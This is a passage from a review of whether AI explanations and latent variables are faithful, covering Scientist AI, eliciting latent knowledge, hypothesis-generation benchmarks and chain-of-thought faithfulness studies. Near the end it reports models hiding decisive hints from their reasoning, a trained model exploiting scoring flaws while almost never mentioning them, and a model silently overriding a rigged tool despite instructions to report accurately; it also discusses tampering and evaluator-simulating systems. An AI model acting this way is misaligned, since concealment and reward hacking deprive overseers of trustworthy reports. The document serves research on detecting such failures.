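Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the reuse of words across many contexts anchors the meanings of the variables. Bengio and colleagues develop this into an argument about compression. The sentence x appears as a hypothesis, as the content of many people's claims, in paraphrases and translations, and in inferences to and from other sentences. The shortest model of all these uses would give x the same meaning throughout. A nonstandard meaning might fit some of the uses, but it would generally conflict with others or require the model to include extra machinery to avoid the conflict.

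Some kinds of reuse are much better anchors than others. Suppose a Predictor has learned four sentences about trains back to front, so that its probability for each is really the probability that the sentence is false:

| Relation between two sentences | Correct probabilities | Reversed probabilities | Reversal detectable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Late" means the same as "delayed" | 0.26 and 0.26 | 0.74 and 0.74 | No |
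| "Twenty minutes late" implies "late" | 0.05 and 0.26 | 0.95 and 0.74 | Yes |
| "Late" excludes "early" | 0.26 and 0.10 | 0.74 and 0.90 | Yes |

Synonyms are poor anchors, because a Predictor that misreads both words in the same way still passes the test. Implications and exclusions are better because they can expose the reversed Predictor. In the second row it is more confident of the stronger statement than of the weaker one, and in the third its probabilities for two incompatible statements add up to 1.64. But even these relations wouldn't detect a Predictor that reads x as "most passengers believe x", because passengers who believe that the train was twenty minutes late generally also believe that it was late.

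A private code is harder to detect. The Explainer chooses the sentences and the Predictor evaluates them, so training could give a sentence a meaning that no outsider would guess. For example, "a signal failed" could come to mean "a signal failed or it is Monday". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calculates that ten extra bits of description reduce a theory's prior probability by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The calculation concerns hidden goals, but it applies equally to hidden meanings. Ten bits is a serious penalty for a code that doesn't improve predictions, but a code that improves them by just 0.001 bits per record makes up the difference after 10,000 records. An honest model could make the same gain by adding "it is Monday" as a separate variable, but compression favours the honest model only if its description is at most as long as the code's.

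The training data may also cover too narrow a range of cases to settle what a phrase means. Suppose that whenever a relay failed in the old signals, a red lamp lit up on the controller's desk, and people called this "a signal fault". The railway then installs signals without lamps. A Predictor that interprets the phrase as "a relay failed" and one that interprets it as "the lamp lit up" fit the old records equally well, but they give different answers when a relay fails in the new signals. (The philosopher Nelson Goodman used his invented predicate "grue" to show that a similar problem is completely general.) Bengio and colleagues require future events to follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones, which helps to predict what relays will do but doesn't show what the phrase refers to. They also require the Predictor to express any remaining ambiguity as uncertainty. That is the right standard,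 but a Predictor can meet it only if both interpretations were found during training.

They treat these claims as assumptions that any real system would have to test. They suggest checking whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, whether they stay consistent when statements imply or contradict one another, and whether factual questions still work in subjects where the data contained only people's claims. The paraphrase test would catch a code tied to one form of words, but not one that carried over to every paraphrase. Comparing answers with verified facts kept out of the training data would be more informative, since a consistent misreading can pass any test that compares the Predictor only with itself.

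### Two sources and a hidden truth

A small example shows what people's statements can reveal about a truth that nobody has recorded. Ann and Ben each judge the same long list of yes-or-no claims about the railway. Half the claims are true, each judge is equally accurate on true and false claims, and their errors are independent. If Ann is right with probability a and Ben with probability b, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

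P(agree) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

If Ann and Ben both have an accuracy of 0.8, they agree on a fraction 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 of the claims. If their accuracies are 0.95 and 0.7, the fraction is 0.665 + 0.015 = 0.68. Either way, they both say yes to 34% of the claims, both say no to 34%, and disagree in each direction on 16%. The two models are observationally equivalent, so no number of verdicts can distinguish them.

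The two models still give different probabilities when Ann says yes and Ben says no. The claim is 50% likely to be true under the first and 0.285/0.32, or 89%, under the second. Other pairs of accuracies also produce 68% agreement, ranging from Ann always being right and Ben being right 68% of the time to the reverse. The probability that a disputed claim is true can therefore be anything from 0 to 100%.

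Now add a third judge, Cara, whose errors are independent of the others'. Let c = 2a − 1 for a judge with accuracy a, so that c is 1 for someone who is always right and 0 for someone who tosses a coin. Two judges then agree with probability (1 + c₁c₂)/2, and their agreement rate reveals the product c₁c₂. If Cara agrees with Ann on 65% of the claims and with Ben on 65%, the three products are 0.36 for Ann and Ben, 0.30 for Ann and Cara, and 0.30 for Ben and Cara. Therefore

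c_Ann² = (0.36 × 0.30) / 0.30 = 0.36,

and c_Ann is either 0.6 or −0.6. The positive value gives accuracies of 0.8 for Ann, 0.8 for Ben and 0.75 for Cara. The negative value gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0.25, which describes three people who are usually wrong about claims whose truth values are the reverse of those in the first solution. Cara has to know something for this to work. If she tossed a coin, two of the products would be zero and the equation would be 0/0.

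A few verified facts make it possible to distinguish the original explanation from the swapped one. Each measurement that confirms one of Ann's verdicts multiplies the odds that her accuracy is 0.8 rather than 0.2 by four, and each measurement that refutes one divides them by four. If she is right about four of five checked claims, the odds rise by a factor of 4³ = 64. In Scientist AI, the factual observations would serve as the verified facts, and Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to use the recorded names, venues and dates to judge each source's reliability.

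This result is encouraging for the design because a handful of checks can calibrate the judges for thousands of unchecked claims. But the calculation assumes that the judges' errors are independent and that the judges are as accurate about the unchecked claims as about the checked ones.

### When the sources share a belief

The verdicts of Ann, Ben and Cara identify whatever the three have in common, which need not be the truth. Suppose they all report common belief, with independent errors and accuracies of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.75. Their verdicts have exactly the same distribution as before, but the recovered variable is now "most people believe x", though the model may still label it "x".

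The mistake can be large. Suppose that common belief is right about only 60% of the claims in some class that nobody can check. If Ann and Ben both say yes to one of these claims, someone who treats the shared variable as the truth will give the claim a probability of 94%. The correct figure is 0.94 × 0.6 + 0.06 × 0.4, or about 59%.

Bengio and colleagues reply that people's beliefs usually have causes in the world, and that a single fact, such as a property of a chemical compound, can explain many people's claims in many places. A model that treated each claim as an unexplained fact about its author would be longer and would predict less. This is a good argument that an accurate model will contain some variable for the compound's property, but a weaker argument that the model will attach the sentence x to that variable. People write what they believe, so given an author's belief, the truth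 usually adds nothing to a model's prediction of what the author writes. The Explainer has to include a variable called x, but this rule doesn't determine what the variable represents.

Verified facts can expose the confusion between truth and common belief, provided that common belief is wrong about some of them. Suppose it is right about 90% of the verified claims, and Ann and Ben are each right about 74%. If their errors were independent given the truth, both would be wrong about 0.26², or 6.8%, of the claims. In fact both are wrong about 10%, because common belief misleads them on the same claims. Among 1,000 verified claims, that is 100 shared errors instead of 68, far too many to attribute to chance. But if common belief is right about every verified claim, it always matches the truth, and adding more such claims will not help. A designer should therefore look for verified facts that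 surprised people, which are much rarer than verified facts in general.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a more dramatic version of the same problem. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose forecasts look good to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere to forecast the images correctly. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train the predictor to report the tampering.

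The obvious method is to add an output called the reporter, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People would train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, hoping to get a "direct translator", which converts the predictor's internal variables into human terms. But they may get a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would conclude from the same video. Both give the correct answer in every training case, so they have the same loss. They differ only in the cases that matter, where the video would fool a person.

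*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a theorem. It represents training as a causal graph with extra nodes for the system's decisions and its reward. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the answer that the system's own model of the world makes most probable. A system is robustly capable if it behaves optimally under every permitted change in the distribution. An evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess, and an evaluation simulator is a system that always gives that guess.

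They prove two main results:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable systems may produce an evaluation simulator.

Suppose an engineer labels 10,000 pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and mislabels 100 of them in a predictable way. An honest system that knows the truth matches 99% of the labels, and an evaluation simulator matches all of them, so training favours the simulator. If the engineer makes no mistakes, both systems match every label. In the proof for this case, "match the truth" and "match the evaluator" have the same optimal behaviour throughout training. A strategy that might produce any system with optimal behaviour might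 therefore produce one that follows the evaluator when the two objectives require different behaviour. This argument closely resembles the one about observationally equivalent models, with training behaviour in place of observations.

The theorem gives no probability of getting a simulator, only that it may happen, and it doesn't apply to a strategy that favours honest systems for some other reason. It therefore shows that correct labels alone don't guarantee an honest system, which is a much weaker result than the paper's title suggests.

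The theorem also assumes that the system and the evaluator model the world with the same variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. This is generous, because a system with reparametrized variables may have nothing that corresponds to "the diamond is on the pedestal". Friedl and colleagues set such mismatches aside and note that without the assumption, it may be unclear what an honest answer would be. Relaxing the assumption is therefore unlikely to make the problem easier.

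Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to Scientist AI, but this is doubtful for the 2026 version as its designers specify it. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective with only one optimum, the exact Bayesian posterior, so two Predictors that give different answers to even one question cannot both be optimal. When no record settles a question, however, the posterior depends on the prior. The choice between the direct translator and the simulator therefore depends on the prior rather than on the training procedure.

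Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully solved the problem. They worry most that the network may hold beliefs that never appear in its stated explanations. A summary of a talk by Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argues that the design still gives sufficient safety guarantees because the system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. Even if that is right, a sincere system can still use "x is true" to mean that people believe x.

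### Whether simplicity favours honesty

A prior that favours short descriptions could break the tie in favour of the direct translator, depending on how many bits each alternative adds to the rest of the model.

To predict what people write, a model needs some account of how they form beliefs. A simulator can reuse that account, so it may need only a short extra instruction to report the belief. A direct translator has to connect the model's own variables to human words, which could take a much longer instruction if those variables are, for example, the contents of every point in the vault. If the simulator needs 20 extra bits and the translator needs 50, the simulator is 2³⁰, or about a billion, times more probable under the prior. If the model's variables are close to human concepts, the translator could easily need fewer extra bits than the simulator.

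This last possibility is the best case for Scientist AI, because its designers want the variables to be sentences from the start. A sentence that already has its ordinary meaning needs no translation. But this assumes that the sentences have already been anchored to their ordinary meanings, so simplicity can't also be the reason to believe that they have been.

Limits on computation may help. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that they favour theories whose conclusions take little computation to draw. Reading off whether the diamond is there may take less computation than simulating a person who watches the video and judges whether it is there. This advantage shrinks if the same network already simulates people to predict their statements. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to penalize dishonest reporters and argued that none was sufficient.

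The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in, and the 2025 proposal acknowledged that the choice of language was an important question. A theory that is ten bits shorter than its rival in one language might be ten bits longer in another, which would change the prior odds from 1,024 to 1 in its favor to 1,024 to 1 against it. Designers could justifiably choose a language that makes the direct translator short if they had independent reasons from outside the data.

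### Averaging over rival explanations

Bayesians reply that nobody needs to choose a single explanation. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine two theories that fit all past observations equally well, and explain that Scientist AI would average over both. This improves on ordinary training, which doesn't favor a mixture of two equally good explanations over complete confidence in one of them. If one explanation predicts that a drug is deadly, a doctor would want the answer to reflect some of that risk.

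The average still needs weights, and between observationally equivalent explanations the data never change them. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂,

P(H₁|data) / P(H₂|data) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(data|H₁) / P(data|H₂)].

If H₁ and H₂ are observationally equivalent, the last factor is exactly 1 for every possible data set. Suppose someone starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of accuracies of 0.8 and 0.8 for Ann and Ben, and then sees them agree on 68% of the claims. The table shows the odds against two rivals, one equivalent and one not:

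| Claims judged | Odds against (0.95, 0.7), which also predicts 68% agreement | Odds against (0.9, 0.6), which predicts 58% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 100 | 3 to 1 | 25 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 to 1 | 4.6 billion to 1 |

Data rule out the second rival very quickly but have no effect on the first. Averaging over the two equivalent models, a claim that Ann affirms and Ben denies has a probability of 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 89%, or 60%. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 3 instead of 3 to 1 would get 79%. Two people with these different starting odds would still disagree after a million claims, even if both followed Bayes' rule correctly.

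*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* requires a single valid probability for each question, and argues that Bayes' rule supplies one unless the question assumes something with probability zero. This is correct for a fixed prior, but a different prior would give a different unique answer. Bengio and colleagues accept that the posterior can be mistaken. They also point out that some causal models can't be told apart, such as one in which an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds and one in which its mass in pounds determines its mass in kilograms. That ambiguity is harmless, but it would be harmful to confuse truth with common belief. Their assumption that the data are informative doesn't rule out this confusion, because they assume only that the records eventually provide as much information about the true model as the observable variables could.

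The weights can determine whether a safety check works. Bengio and colleagues want to withhold a prediction if releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much. Suppose two equivalent explanations put the probability of harm at 90% and 1%, and the check blocks anything above 5%. With equal weights, the average is 45.5%, and the check blocks the prediction. If the explanation that gives 1% is ten bits shorter, it gets 1,024 times the weight of the other, so the average is 1.1% and the prediction goes through. The 2025 proposal suggests rejecting an action that is dangerous under any sufficiently plausible interpretation. This is more cautious, but when two interpretations fit the data equally well, their relative plausibility also comes from the prior, and an interpretation with a probability of 1 in 1,025 might not count as sufficiently plausible.

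An average can also mislead if it leaves out good explanations. GFlowNet training is supposed to find all of them, but it can miss entire groups, according to the 2025 proposal itself. If it had found only the reassuring explanation in this example, it would have reported a 1% risk, with no sign that anything was missing.

A simple precaution is to compute each answer under several reasonable priors. When Ann and Ben both affirm a claim, the two equivalent models give it probabilities of 94% and 98%, so the choice of weights hardly matters. When they disagree, the models give 50% and 89%, and a single average would hide how little the data determine the answer. Fornasiere and colleagues deliberately give Scientist AI no drive to resolve such ambiguities by experiment, so its users have to notice the wide range and find someone like Cara to help resolve it.

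## Whether an explanation is faithful to the data

Reporting the range of answers from rival explanations is an honest way to handle disagreement, but it doesn't show which explanation is true. Showing that requires evidence about the process that produced the data. Researchers can use four tests, from weakest to strongest: whether the explanation sounds right to readers, whether it predicts held-out data, whether its predictions hold when conditions change, and whether it matches a generating process that the tester already knows.

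### Passing one test and failing the next

Hypotheses can be plausible without improving predictions. In *HypoBench*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to explain outcomes such as which of two tweets gets more retweets. When the models worked only from research papers, a language model judge rated their hypotheses 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5 for plausibility, higher than those from most methods that used data. The models predicted 61.4% of outcomes correctly on average with these hypotheses, compared with 62.9% without any.

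An explanation can also predict held-out data perfectly but fail when conditions change. McCormick illustrates this with Mendel's peas. Mendel crossed round yellow peas with wrinkled green ones, then crossed the offspring with each other, which gave round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green peas in the ratio 9:3:3:1. A rival account ignores inheritance and treats shape and colour as two weighted coin flips, each with a 3/4 chance of the dominant trait. It predicts (3/4)² = 9/16 round yellow peas, 3/16 of each mixed type and 1/16 wrinkled green, as Mendel's rule does. More peas from the same cross cannot distinguish the two accounts. But if we cross a first-generation plant with a wrinkled green one, Mendel's rule predicts a quarter of each type, while the coin-flip account still predicts 9/16 round yellow.

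An explanation can also predict correctly under changed conditions and still describe the wrong process. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) gives the example of a rule that customers become six percentage points more likely to leave once 47 days have passed since their last purchase. A rival rule with a threshold of 60 days would also correctly predict the result of an experiment that lengthens the gap from 30 days to 70. An experiment would show that the rival is wrong only if it crossed one threshold but not the other, for example by comparing 40 days with 50.

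The strongest test requires knowing the answer, so researchers can't apply it to an open question. Instead, they apply it to a method's results on simulated data, where the answer is known, to decide how far to trust the method.

### Predicting well while ignoring the latent variables

A third commuter believes that signal faults occur on half of all mornings and that the train is late 26% of the time whether there is a fault or not. Her probability of a late train is 0.5 × 0.26 + 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.26, which is as good a prediction as anyone's. But her latent variable does not explain why the train is late, because her posterior for a fault on a late morning is still 50%, the same as her prior.

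Neural networks can end up in the same position, which researchers call posterior collapse. A variational autoencoder learns by maximizing

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where q(z|x) is the encoder's estimate of the posterior and the expectation is over values of z drawn from it. The left-hand term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the KL term charges for the information that z carries about x. A decoder that can predict each word of a sentence from the words before it gains little from z, so training may set q(z|x) equal to the prior and avoid the charge. Bowman and colleagues met this problem in 2015, in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*. They reduced it by introducing the charge gradually and by hiding some of the earlier words from the decoder.

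The posterior can collapse even when Bayes' rule is applied exactly, as it does for the third commuter, although many researchers blamed the training procedure. In *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2021), Wang, Blei and Cunningham showed that the exact posterior equals the prior when the likelihood of the data is the same for every latent value. Better inference can't fix this, so they proposed decoders whose output has to depend on z.

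Complete collapse is easy to detect because the KL term is zero. A positive KL term shows that the latent variables carry some information about the data, but they may not correspond to anything in the process that produced the data.

### Equal on test data, different elsewhere

D'Amour and colleagues named a related problem "underspecification" in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. In one of their cases, networks that differed only in their random seed detected eye disease about equally well on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data.

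Underspecification is a milder problem than observational equivalence because underspecified models make different predictions under some conditions. An experimenter who finds those conditions can choose between the models.

In McCormick's simulation, networks agreed more closely when their training data was more varied. The 60 small networks differed only in their random seed and were trained to predict the offspring of two pea plants from the parents' appearance. At first, the training data contained only crosses between round yellow plants, and the networks then had to predict a cross between a round yellow plant and a wrinkled green one. Even among networks with almost the best test loss, the four predicted probabilities differed from the average prediction by a total of 0.095. When the training data also included other crosses, with each cross labelled by type, the figure fell to 0.029.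 The fall is unsurprising because the added data included the cross being tested. The networks could also have agreed without being accurate, since all 60 could have given the coin-flip answer.

HypoBench reports a more encouraging result about transfer. A small language model trained directly on the real-world tasks was 84.7% accurate on data from its original sources, but 77.3% accurate on data from new ones. The best verbal hypotheses, written by a larger model, gave about 76% accuracy on the original sources and 78% on the new ones. This may be because short verbal hypotheses leave out patterns that hold in only one source, although the two test sets may also have differed in difficulty.

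### Models that explain datasets in words

A topic model explains documents by topics, each of which makes some words more probable than others. Chang and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, found that models with a better fit to held-out documents could have topics that made less sense to people. To test whether a topic made sense, they mixed its five most probable words with an intruding word and asked people to find the intruder. "Garlic" is easy to spot among words about railways, but no intruder stands out if the other five words have nothing in common.

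Later methods make the explanation part of the model. In *Explaining Datasets in Words* (2024), Zhong and colleagues use sentences as the parameters of ordinary statistical models. A language model judges whether a sentence such as "complains about a delay" is true of each text, and a clustering or time-series model uses the answers. The method can't adjust a sentence in small steps to improve the fit, so it first finds a direction in a space of text embeddings that fits the data well, then asks a language model to describe the texts furthest along that direction.

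In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) train a sparse autoencoder on text embeddings and select the features that best predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline. A language model then compares texts that activate each selected feature with texts that don't and describes the feature, and that description is the hypothesis. On synthetic data with reference hypotheses, the method scored at least 0.06 higher than the baselines in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of proposals that are correct) with recall (the share of true hypotheses found). On real data, it produced about twice as many statistically significant hypotheses and used a tenth to a hundredth of the computation of recent competing methods.

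A significant hypothesis may still describe a confounder. For example, if members of one party more often represent farming districts, "mentions crops" would predict a speaker's party but reflect their district. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adjusts the selection step for such variables, but only those the researcher has thought of and recorded. Separately trained sparse autoencoders also share only some of their features, so another training run might produce different hypotheses.

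HypoBench measures recovery on synthetic data with known rules, such as invented admissions records in which students with an A in mathematics get in. The recovery score is the share of true features found, multiplied by how accurately the hypotheses describe their effects. A method that finds three features out of four and describes them with an average accuracy of 80% scores 60%. The best model scored 93.8% on the simplest rules, but only 38.8% when the rules combined three or four features. When the researchers reversed the admissions rules, so that students with an F got in, most models still found the simple rules, but average scores on complex ones fell below 15%. The models therefore relied partly on what usually happens in the world, so when a model favors a plausible hypothesis, that is not independent evidence for it. All four models tested date from early 2025 or before, and newer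 ones would probably do better.

### The strongest results of 2026

*Searching for What Matters* gives an agent a table with one to ten million rows and an outcome. The agent is not told which variables matter or how many mechanisms there are. The 15 tables contain 351 planted mechanisms. The evaluator tests each proposal by intervening on the simulation that produced the data. A claimed effect must be within 10% of the true effect, so if the true effect is six percentage points, the claim must be between 5.4 and 6.6.

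The best agent looks for one hypothesis at a time. It subtracts the variation that its accepted hypotheses explain and then searches what is left, so that strong effects don't hide weak ones.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation mining | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Language model without code | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
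| The paper's own agent | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

A proposal counts towards precision if the intervention supports it, even if nobody planted it, while recall requires a match with a planted mechanism. The best agent missed 172 mechanisms. In 119 of these, it identified a variable involved but got the form or size of the effect wrong. A language model proposed the planted mechanisms, which may make them easier for other language models to guess than real ones would be.

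Xie, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, took mechanisms from 244 scientific papers and used them to generate outcomes for unrelated real datasets. They replaced the scientific terms with neutral labels so that an agent could not rely on remembering the published explanation. A separate language model then read only the agent's hypothesis and predicted whether an outcome would rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changed. This prevents a form of collapse in which predictions are good but do not depend on the stated hypothesis.

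| What the separate model read | Correct, easy tasks | Correct, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.7% | 16.8% |
| A hypothesis from the wrong task | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| The best agent's hypothesis | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| The true mechanism in words | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| The true mechanism with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |

Even when the true explanation was given, but only in words, about a sixth of the hard predictions were wrong. A correct verbal hypothesis can therefore describe a class of processes with different consequences.

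The best agent was Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. The other general agents scored 28% to 34% on hard tasks, lower than hypotheses taken from the wrong task, partly because Xie and colleagues treated missing answers as blank hypotheses. A wrong hypothesis also tends to predict a direction, which is sometimes right by chance. On a second measure, which penalizes confident errors, the mismatched hypotheses did much worse than any agent's. Giving two of the agents summaries of how outcomes varied across conditions raised accuracy by ten percentage points, so they had overlooked useful evidence in data they already had.

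*Before the Action* (2026), a newer benchmark, applies weaker tests. It ranks hypotheses for 988 cases mainly through pairwise comparisons, supplemented with rubrics. This is a reasonable way to measure perceived quality, but HypoBench showed that perceived quality can be a poor guide to how well a hypothesis predicts.

### Many explanations, one story

McCormick argues in a June 2026 position paper that language models make an old problem worse. Data often support many incompatible mechanisms, and a language model tends to reduce them to a single fluent account, which McCormick calls "narrative collapse". Listing several causes does not avoid this without also specifying which are incompatible, what each assumes and what evidence would decide between them.

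If two mechanisms produce the same distribution of data but imply different answers to a question, a method that uses only the data gives each answer with the same probability whichever mechanism is real. The probabilities of the two answers can't add up to more than 1, so under at least one of the mechanisms the method is wrong at least half the time. This limit applies to human scientists as much as to language models, but it describes the worst case. If one mechanism has a probability of 90% on other grounds, someone who always chooses it will be wrong only 10% of the time.

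McCormick proposes three standards for anyone who claims to have discovered a mechanism:

- A "mechanism card" states the assumptions about the mechanism and the measurements, what they identify, and at least one result that would refute the claim.
- A "multiplicity statement" describes the explanations that remain possible, and which conclusions they share.
- The evaluation has to include evidence on which the rival mechanisms disagree, such as an intervention or a new environment.

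For the original pea counts, researchers would list the coin flips beside Mendel's rule in the multiplicity statement, and name on the card the cross that distinguishes the two explanations. These requirements are sensible and take little work. Researchers may still prefer simple explanations, but they have to declare that preference as an assumption.

McCormick accepts that whether language models are prone to narrative collapse is an empirical question. In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence by asking models to list every explanation that fits the data. In one task, a model learns which other variables respond when an experimenter disturbs each variable, and has to propose all the causal graphs that would produce these responses. With six variables, GPT-5 found 99.2% of the valid graphs. When 160 graphs fitted the data, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 proposed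 only valid graphs in 160 attempts, but found just 58% to 72% of the full set.

Chen, Lin and colleagues interpret this as a collapse onto favoured explanations, which seems too strong for this task. Drawing 160 times at random, with replacement, from the 160 graphs would find 63% of them on average. The models had access to their earlier proposals and should have done better than that, but they clearly did not just repeat a few graphs. The evidence of bias is stronger in a task about genetic interactions. In one experiment on that task, none of seven models found any of the valid formulas with more than three logical operators. Explicitly asking for complex formulas helped four of the models, but the best of them still found only 17%.

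These results count against the idea that language models can't represent rival explanations, but they don't show what a model does when a user simply asks why something happened. McCormick says the position would be weaker if, in some class of observational settings, declared assumptions reliably settled or bounded claims about mechanisms and language models reliably reported the remaining limits. A direct test of the claim about language models would give the same ambiguous data to models and scientists and count how often each group presents one explanation as settled. If the models did no worse, the identification problem would remain, but there would be no reason to single out language models. Benchmarks that reward only a single planted mechanism can't provide this test, and may encourage narrative collapse if their data fit several mechanisms.

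### What a recovery score measures

When researchers know the true latent variables, they usually measure recovery with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average correlation between true and learned variables under the best one-to-one matching. A perfect score is supposed to mean recovery up to order and scale. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, found that 25 of 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA used it. They then constructed representations with known faults to see whether the score would reveal them:

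| Learned representation | MCC | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Blends of strongly correlated variables | Up to 0.97 | No variable individually |
| One variable out of ten | 1.0 | A tenth of the variables |
| The sine and cosine of each variable | About 0.85 | Every variable, from its pair |
| Random numbers, with few samples | 0.83 | Nothing |

Correlation between the true variables can raise the MCC. Suppose that the true variables z₁ and z₂ each have variance 1 and have correlation ρ, and that a network learns 3z₁ + 2z₂ and 2z₁ + 3z₂ instead. Each learned variable then has a correlation of (3 + 2ρ)/√(13 + 12ρ) with the true variable it is matched to. The MCC is 0.83 when ρ is 0 and 0.98 when ρ is 0.9, although the network blends the variables the same way in both cases. This is a problem for causal representation learning, which aims to recover variables that depend on each other.

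Random numbers score well because the matching step chooses the best of many chance correlations. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues advise against trusting the MCC when there is more than one learned variable for every ten samples. That rule seems too simple, because the score of a random representation doesn't depend only on this ratio. Their own approximate formula for that score is √(2 log m / n), for m learned variables and n samples. It gives 0.48 for 10 variables and 20 samples but only 0.05 for 4,096 variables and 8,192 samples, though the ratio is the same. I think their other recommendation is better, which is to report the score of a random representation of the same size alongside the real one.

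A common alternative is R², the share of the variance in the true variables that a linear model can predict from the learned ones. It is much less sensitive to correlations and chance, but any invertible linear mixture of the true variables gets a perfect score. The right score therefore depends on the equivalence class that a theorem guarantees. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026), for example, uses the MCC where its theory guarantees recovery of individual variables, and R² where it guarantees recovery of only a subspace.

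High scores in earlier work are not necessarily wrong. For example, correlation between the true variables could have inflated the scores that Buchholz and colleagues reported for causally related variables, but it probably doesn't fully explain them, because an ordinary variational autoencoder scored far lower on the same data.

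## Whether an explanation is faithful to the predictor

Researchers can test how well a method recovers the process behind the data by using a simulation in which that process is known. To find out why a predictor produced a particular output, they have to experiment on the predictor itself.

### The tool that returned 492

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. The model's instructions required it to report results accurately, yet it answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

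The answer in the reply, 491, is correct, but it didn't come from the tool. Features for "ends in 91" were already active on the original problem, before the model called the tool. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to an output, showed that this early answer outweighed the tool's result. A user who saw only the reply would conclude that the tool had calculated 491.

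If the tool had worked, both sources would have given 491, and we couldn't have told from the reply which one the model had used. Most experiments on stated reasoning likewise separate causes that usually lead to the same answer.

### Planting a hint

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. One way to test whether this reasoning is faithful is to add a hint to a question, see whether the hint changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

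In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 reasoning tasks. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct answer was always (A). Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. Of 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, only one mentioned the bias.

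Later models trained to reason at length disclosed what influenced their answers more often, but still less than half the time. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models six kinds of hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. They also trained a model in six environments where it could earn reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the environments it mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

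These experiments give strong evidence about one cause, because the researchers know that the hint changed the answer. They don't show how often reasoning leaves out a decisive cause in ordinary use. Hase and Potts found in 2026 that a training method gained 35 percentage points with planted hints but only 2 on more general questions.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for failures without planting anything in the prompts. They asked pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". A model that systematically answers "yes" to both, with a plausible argument each time, can't be getting both answers from the facts. GPT-4o mini showed such a pattern on 13% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7%, compared with 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The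 low rates are reassuring about this failure, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet also left three-quarters of the decisive hints out of its stated reasoning, so consistent answers don't guarantee that the reasoning is complete.

### Cutting and editing the reasoning

Another approach is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short at different points, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue. Writing out the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three of eight multiple-choice tasks, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning than smaller ones did.

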